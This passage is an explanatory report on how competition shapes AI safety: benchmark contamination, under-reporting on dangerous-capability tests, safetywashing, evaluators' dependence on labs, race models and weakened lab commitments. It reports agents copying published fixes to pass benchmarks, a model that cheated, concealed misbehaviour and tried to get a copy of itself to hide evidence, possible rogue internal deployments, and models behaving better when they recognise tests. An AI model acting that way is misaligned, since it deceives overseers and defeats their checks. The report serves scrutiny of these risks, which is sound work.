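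OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its staff had found much less contamination in that benchmark, but Cursor's audit showed that agents went on to copy published fixes from its git history and the web.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions secret while publishing what it is meant to measure and why its scores are valid. The makers of the SAT, an American university entrance test, do the same. Truong and colleagues cite economic theory, which suggests that an agent who knows that several tasks count, but not how much each one counts, may spread its effort across them instead of putting everything into one. Hiding how much each task counts works best when the agent dislikes risk and knows better than whoever rewards it which tasks it does well. Secrecy is harder to maintain with AI than with schoolchildren, because anyone who tests a model over the internet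 has to send the questions to the company being tested. Secrecy also requires people to trust whoever holds the questions. Truong and colleagues warn that a firm that runs a private benchmark and sells services to developers might shape the benchmark to suit its clients.

### Famous problems as a benchmark

Unsolved mathematical problems are an attractive test of advanced models because they have no published answers that could leak, but they may still be bad targets. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

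The link between solutions and understanding used to be strong. Solving a famous problem usually took a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it could go into a textbook. The signatories say that AI companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper account of the new methods or the earlier work they used. Such a solution may be correct and still leave people understanding little more than before. In the terms of Goodhart's law, this is a causal failure, because human insight used to produce both the solutions and the understanding, and companies have found another way to produce the solutions.

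In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) tells a story that illustrates the signatories' point well. At about the age of 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempt failed, but it led to the discovery that taking differences between successive powers, then differences of those differences, eventually gives a constant sequence. Gowers later understood that subject much better for having played with it. Gowers didn't sign because mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and the declaration seems to treat only the first attitude as right.

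Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, and can study a machine's proofs as they study each other's. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks the complaint about companies is naive, since nobody should have expected a corporation to share mathematicians' aims. Doğan also notes that universities have long counted papers and citations when they hire, a criticism Kerr made decades earlier.

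This case differs from Llama 4's special version because the results are real. A correct proof of an open problem is about as good as any benchmark for showing that a model can do hard mathematics, although an announcement of one success may leave out how many other problems the model failed to solve. The mathematicians complain that a measure that works for investors can damage something the companies were never rewarded for protecting.

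### Reasons not to find danger

Companies want high scores on coding and mathematics tests. On tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a company may prefer a low score, because a high score can require it to delay a release or pay for stronger protection. Selective reporting can lower a score as much as it can raise one, since the lowest of 27 equally good measurements falls about two standard errors below the true value.

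A company can get a reassuring test result without falsifying anything if it stops testing early. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that testers can uncover only with the right prompts and tools, and each week of work gives them a 20 percent chance of finding these. They would miss the ability 64 percent of the time if they stopped after two weeks, compared with 11 percent if they continued for ten.

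Anthropic has said that its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks, created this incentive. Earlier versions listed capability thresholds and implied that the company would pause if it reached one without adequate protections. Because reaching a threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

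The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, though it also helped Anthropic justify dropping its promise to pause. Williams and Freund give no example of a threshold that Anthropic reached and failed to declare. Anthropic evidently didn't always give in to the incentive, since it put in place a demanding set of protections called ASL-3. But the old policy made honest reporting burdensome, so outsiders had less reason to trust a report that a model was below a threshold.

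Companies also set the thresholds at which their own safety requirements apply. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, the next threshold for AI research was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model might well replace a junior researcher without doubling the speed of the whole field. The old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level, but the new one would not.

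Such a change may be justified, since a company learns from applying its definitions, and thresholds written in 2023 may have turned out to be badly chosen. But the people who choose the definition know roughly what their next model can do, and outsiders generally don't. Williams and Freund make a related criticism of an escape clause in the old policy, which allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors had weaker ones. If Anthropic had relied on this clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the danger, even if that was untrue.

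Measurements near a threshold often leave room for judgement too. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR still had to say whether the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, and it concluded that the model did not. That may well be right, but METR relied partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which had the most to lose from a different conclusion.

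### Calling capability safety

A developer can also look safer by choosing safety measures that improve whenever its models become more capable. Critics call this *safetywashing*, by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting products. In a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on many ordinary benchmarks into a single score for general capability, and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it.

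Suppose a company tests whether its models repeat common misconceptions. A larger model gives fewer wrong answers because it has learned more facts, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. If the company reports the improvement as progress in safety, it takes credit for work it would have done anyway to sell a better product. Investors and regulators who reward the score may then encourage more capability research while believing they are encouraging safety.

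A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for someone who asks about medicines, whatever caused the improvement. The objection is to using the score as evidence of extra effort on safety. To show that effort, a company needs a measure that could get worse as models become more capable. Reward hacking is a good candidate, because violations on SWE-bench Pro first rose steeply as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models improved and then fell. Greater capability alone can't easily explain both changes. Companies could still game this measure, for example by training models that behave better when they recognise a test.

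### What evaluators give up for access

Outside evaluators may not solve this problem, because they have incentives of their own. Those who want to examine unreleased models need the companies' permission, and may not get it again if they embarrass the companies too much.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. Under the agreements, the companies couldn't veto the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledges that the companies could redact confidential information about themselves, and that it mentioned redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting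 details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

The companies could also leave silently before they had approved the use of their confidential information. This is much like withdrawing a score from Chatbot Arena. If a company can see how an assessment is going and leave without anyone knowing, the published assessments will tend to be favourable. All four companies named in the report stayed, so the option doesn't seem to have distorted their results much, but readers of a future report with fewer participants might not know whether other companies had left.

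METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected smaller decisions as well. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such a claim anyway, but one that didn't depend on the companies' goodwill might have investigated further until it could confirm or refute the claim. Customers and regulators would also want the comparisons that METR tried not to invite.

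The terms for testing GPT-5.6 Sol were stricter because OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood informally that the review was meant to protect confidential information. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

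### What outside tests have exposed

Despite these constraints, METR's findings were unflattering. Besides Sol's record level of cheating, METR reported that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. In one internal incident that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR concluded in its pilot report that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down, but expected this to change within months.

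These reports make it hard to believe that companies simply trade access for silence. They also give companies a reason not to keep or share records of incidents. OpenAI gave METR records of its own incidents, and METR published some of what it learned. A rival that kept no such records, or refused to share them, would have avoided the bad publicity. METR tries to counteract this incentive by praising OpenAI's monitoring and openness, but a company probably values such praise less than a clean report.

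Other evaluators did not need good relations with developers. Singh and colleagues collected much of their evidence from Chatbot Arena's public data and website, and Cursor needed only the transcripts of released models to find that the models were copying repairs. Competitors and customers have good reasons to look for inflated scores, although a competitor may also exaggerate what it finds. Outside scrutiny has had some effect, since LMArena changed its rules after both the audit and the Llama 4 dispute.

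Outsiders can only test what a company releases. They can't see how a model behaves inside the company, how many versions it discarded, or how long its staff searched for a dangerous ability. METR says that nobody can use ordinary pre-release tests to check whether models are merely getting better at evading their monitors, because this requires deep access to a company's internal systems. For now, evaluators get that access largely on terms the company has agreed to.

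## Why would a developer that values safety cut it when rivals do?

A company may cut safety work even if its managers want safe AI, because the results of caution depend on what competitors do. If a careful developer spends three more months on testing while a rival releases a similar model, the careful developer may lose customers, and the public may use the less tested model anyway. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, fit this situation.

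### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Suppose two developers each decide whether to take care or to rush. Each gets 3 if both take care and 1 if both rush, and a careful developer facing a hasty one gets 0. The kind of game they are in depends on what a lone hasty developer gets:

| Your choice | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, if a lone hasty developer gets 4 | 4 | 1 |
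| Rush, if a lone hasty developer gets 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both take care and 1 if both rush, and a developer that takes care while its rival rushes gets 0. If a developer that rushes alone gets 4, each gets one point more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 1, although they could have had 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If a developer that rushes alone gets 2, each does best by doing what its rival does. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. A developer that thinks its rival will take care with probability p expects 3p points from taking care and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from rushing, so taking care is better only if p is above one half. Two developers that both want to be careful can therefore still end up rushing because each doubts the other.

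How much an AI developer gains by rushing while its rivals stay careful depends on how long its lead lasts and how much of the damage from a careless release falls on that developer. If customers switch to whichever model is best that month, a short lead earns little and the game resembles a stag hunt. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma if the first company to automate its own research would pull permanently ahead.

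How often the developers compete also matters. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and if one rushes even once, its rival rushes in every later round. A developer then does better by always taking care than by rushing if the chance of another round is always above one third. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the rushing, that chance must be above 58 percent, so secrecy makes care harder to sustain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, but that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round.

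They list five conditions that make cooperation likelier, each of which changes one number in the games above:

| Condition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p, the chance that the rival takes care |
| Shared upside | Raises the 3 for mutual care |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 for a careful developer whose rival rushes |
| Low advantage | Lowers the 4 or 2 for a lone hasty developer |
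| Shared downside | Lowers the 1 for mutual haste |

Fining a developer 2 for rushing while its rival takes care would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each developer would then do better to take care only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If the payoff for taking care while the rival rushes were also raised from 0 to just above 1, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

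Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 that blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any one company to slow down alone. The signatories are describing a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if all the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma of the headline, each company would want to keep racing even after its rivals had slowed. We can't tell from the petition which situation the companies are in, because the signatories don't decide what their employers do.

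### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up in a race with one winner. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. The other teams' safety levels don't directly affect the risk.

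Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

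s = μ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Enmity also makes the race more dangerous because it makes losing worse. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then decides more of the outcome and teams gain less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for two other cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. For μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

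| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities is dangerous here because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

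These results have exceptions. When skill and enmity both matter little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

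The effect of adding teams also depends on newcomers being as capable, on average, as the existing teams. A weak newcomer wouldn't pressure the others to cut safety. Enmity is the same for all teams in the model, whereas a real company may trust one competitor and fear another. The effect of information depends on teams choosing their safety level once, without being able to react to each other afterwards.

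### What happens when rivals can react

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that last assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, two firms keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm that sees its rival speed up can retaliate by racing too, and this threat can keep both at a safe pace. If new capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

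Companies that release several models a year can react to one another, so this is the more realistic assumption. But it helps only if they can see what their rivals are building internally.

Whether firms race also depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable. Between these thresholds, the firms can either sustain a safe pace or race constantly.

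With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would do better at a safe pace. But if the rival never slows down, the leader gets 0.340 from slowing down temporarily and 0.345 from racing at once, so it races. This is a stag hunt in which the leader's two payoffs differ by only 0.005, so a small reward for caution would be enough to make it slow down.

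*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The possible loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares waiting with acting. That reasoning holds only if a developer's own choice barely changes the risk. With dozens of reckless competitors, its choice might make little difference, but one of three leading companies has good reason to think its own care matters.

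Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so firms "may as well participate". In this model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too.

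Gan is less hopeful about unilateral restraint in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research, set to serve the labs' joint interest, would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. If one lab observes the limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

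Gan also asks why the labs go so fast. At the racing pace, a month's delay would lower the total hazard by 8.3 points, where a point is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe when risks are small. A lab that was merely impatient, and counted only its own third of the harm, would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.75 points. The desire to win must explain the gap between the two figures. But Gan chose the strength of that desire so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, and took both the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked example. The calculation shows how rivalry could outweigh a very large shared danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is that large.

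### People in a simulated race

Experiments can test whether people behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play a development race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

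People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were substantially more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did, as expected in a stag hunt.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. The link between falling behind and unsafe play was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. Each setback also affected only one player, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a disaster that hits everyone.

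### "Better us than them"

Many developers who worry about AI justify building it by saying that someone will build it anyway. This argument works if a careful developer is safer than whoever would take its place, by enough to make up for however much it makes others rush, even if it does some harm itself.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He says Anthropic has instead tried to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy its safety work in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the risks depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models. If several groups can build powerful AI, a group that abstains leaves those choices to the others.

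An incident in early 2026 supports part of this. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses.

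Whether joining the race reduces the danger depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 percent if an existing developer wins and 6 percent if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning and doesn't affect the others, its entry lowers the overall risk to 8.7 percent. If its entry makes the others hurry, so that their risk rises to 12 percent, the overall risk returns to 10 percent. If the newcomer has also overrated its own caution and its true risk is 9 percent, the overall risk rises to 11 percent.

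Every competitor can make the same argument. Three companies may each believe they are safer than the other two, but at most one can be right. The belief is also a form of enmity, since a company that holds it thinks a rival's victory would be bad for the world. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the enmity of five uninformed teams from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 20 to 60 percent. A sincere concern for safety can therefore make a race more dangerous if it leads companies to distrust each other.

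These beliefs are hard to check because a company sees little of its rivals' internal safety work, and its managers stand to gain money and status from thinking they are the responsible ones. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. This would be an example of low enmity, but OpenAI would have had to decide whether a competitor fit that description.

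The argument also supports being in the race more than it supports any particular speed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". If he is right, fear of authoritarian rivals is a reason to stay near the front but not a good reason to skip tests.

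### When safety pays

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by dropping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make a company pay for much of the harm it causes. AI companies face the same pressures, and even a developer that cares only about profit has reasons to be careful if it has a long-term interest in its reputation.

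Some customers reward restraint. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, though publicity alone may explain part of the rise. Businesses that let an agent work on their files have a more lasting reason to pay for one that doesn't cheat or delete things. Some safety work also improves the product directly. In the Qwen team's experiment, training with the monitor that penalised shortcuts produced a model that solved about 50 percent more tasks honestly.

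Rushing may also gain a company less than it expects. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research, know more about the market and face less uncertainty about regulation. The race may also have no end, so that each release wins only a temporary lead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can even make firms too slow to release, because each waits to learn from the others' experience. They also find that premature release becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike.

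Staff can also push a company toward safety, since it needs skilled researchers and many of them care about what they are building. Insurers can charge a careless company more, and courts can make it pay for damage. But insurance and lawsuits don't work well for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

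Customers are also more likely to reward a developer for protecting them than for protecting other people. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that customers had complained about how often Anthropic's newest models refused requests. The company then released versions that would intervene in 85 percent fewer medical and biology questions. This may have been an improvement, because many of the refused requests were legitimate. But customers complain when a legitimate request is refused, while the people a biological safeguard protects don't know it has helped them, so market pressure tends to loosen such safeguards whether or not they were too strict.

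### Aircraft, diesel cars and nuclear plants

Aviation is the most encouraging comparison, because airlines compete fiercely on price while flying remains very safe. A crash is public, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people judge airlines by whether they are on time and avoid crashes, but tolerate significant failures in AI.

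Even so, competition has endangered passengers. In 2011, after Airbus won large orders for a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. A flaw in the new version's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. This cost Boeing billions of dollars, but the prospect of such losses had not prevented the mistake.

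Volkswagen's diesel fraud is a worse precedent. The company sold about 11 million cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Drivers had no way to notice, and the harm fell on people who breathed the air. The fraud lasted for years until independent researchers measured emissions on the road, and it eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

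AI shares some features with both industries. When an agent deletes a customer's data, the customer notices, as people notice a crash. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, or a company makes misuse slightly easier, the resulting harm may be as hard to trace as the harm from exhaust fumes.

Askell and colleagues compare two industries that tried to regulate themselves. Observers generally consider the US nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose sanctions. In terms of the two games, a regulator that can punish a company for cutting safety when others don't makes rushing less advantageous and gives every company more reason to trust the others.

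### Money, shares and deadlines

The people inside a developer also face incentives of their own. The cost of computing is probably the largest source of pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company that has promised to spend about six times its cash has to keep growing or raising money. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down alone.

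Developers can also race each other to list on the stock market. When Anthropic began the process in June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts thought going first could be decisive, because investors might not want to buy into two such large listings at once. Axios saw Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion as a threat to Anthropic's lead. Yet OpenAI said in September that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. It also restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its new Astra model to trusted testers, at about the time Anthropic was easing its safeguards. Both companies were seeking investors, so developers can respond to the prospect of a listing in different ways.

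A company that goes public must also describe its risks. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. That is to be expected, since a prospectus is meant to inform people who may buy shares.

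Founders who control a company can protect it from impatient shareholders. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run it indefinitely through a special class of share, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust that helps to govern the company. This makes the founders' and employees' incentives more important. An employee with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 if a delayed release cut the price by 5 percent. The same shares would be worth nothing after a catastrophe, but that loss is less certain and further away. An industry-wide slowdown would cost such an employee much less than a unilateral one, because the company wouldn't lose customers to a competitor. This may be one reason why so many staff could sign a petition for an industry-wide slowdown.

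Release deadlines put especially strong pressure on safety work because the final tests have to wait for a nearly finished model. If a company plans ten weeks of testing but training runs eight weeks late, the testers have two weeks left unless the company delays the launch. In the earlier example of a hidden dangerous ability, that cut would raise the chance of missing the ability from 11 to 64 percent. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet its launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

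## Have safety commitments survived competition so far?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House they would test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. Nine more had signed by July 2024. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check compliance, so companies risked little besides their reputations if they broke their promises.

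### What 16 companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had done what they promised. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent.

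The companies did worst on protecting their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Each company was scored on three indicators, so the other five together earned about 8 of 15 possible points.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. Wang and colleagues also think the promise about weights was a poor fit for some signatories, because those companies mostly don't develop their own models.

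High scores are hard to interpret too. A company earns the point for advancing safety research whether it spends a little or a lot, and whether or not it would have done the research anyway. Companies also decide what to publish, so they can game the score, like any proxy measure, by writing more about what they already do.

Companies could also dispute what the original July 2023 text covered. It applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market, so a company whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could say that it had promised nothing about them. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

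The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Several of them compete hardest to build the most capable models, so the study doesn't support the simple idea that competition makes a company ignore its promises. But they are also large, employ more people who can write safety reports, and attract more scrutiny than a company like Salesforce, which may explain their scores. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether compliance rose or fell as competition increased.

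### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a more demanding text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting the thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. If it couldn't reduce a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

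The companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2025) published a progress report at that time citing its Preparedness Framework, which it had first issued in December 2023, before the Seoul summit. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, at least four of the original signatories had no such framework more than a year after the deadline.

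METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the published frameworks have in common, including a commitment to stop developing a model if dangerous capabilities appear before the company can put protections in place. This is the most important promise in a framework, and competition makes it the hardest to keep.

The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company can therefore move a threshold it finds inconvenient and argue that it has kept its promise. Nobody has the authority to rule otherwise, so companies have made the important changes in their own frameworks.

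### What OpenAI loosened

The table compares three promises with what later replaced them.

| Promise | Earlier wording | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on computing power, July 2023 | 20 percent of the computing power "secured to date", over four years, for research on aligning superintelligence | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
| OpenAI on dangerous models, December 2023 | Release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | From April 2025, release a highly capable model once its risks are "sufficiently minimized", with possible adjustments if a rival has weaker safeguards |
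| Anthropic on pausing, September 2023 | Not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | From February 2026, recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic will "strive to advance" |

OpenAI made the pledge about computing power when it set up a team to work on controlling AI that is much more capable than people. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the promised share. OpenAI did not publish figures that would confirm or refute this.

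Even if OpenAI had kept this promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk each year as the total grew. For example, if the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20. Those 20 would be only 2 percent of the total if the company held 1,000 units four years later. The pledge sounded precise because it included a number, but outsiders knew neither the total nor how much the team used.

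Under the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

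This clause is reasonable in one respect. If criminals can already get a dangerous recipe from one chatbot, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to discuss the subject, and it annoys legitimate customers. But the clause also lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else can weaken their safeguards. If a rival blocks half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still have the stronger safeguards. Other companies could use the same reasoning, and each might truthfully say that its own change added little to the danger.

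Requiring OpenAI to announce such a change is valuable because it gives outsiders something to check. When OpenAI released Astra, which it assessed as its most dangerous model so far, it justified the release by saying that its safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on the clause.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if necessary. The version of 24 February 2026 removed that language. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, out of Anthropic's own commitments and into its recommendations for the industry.

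Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months.

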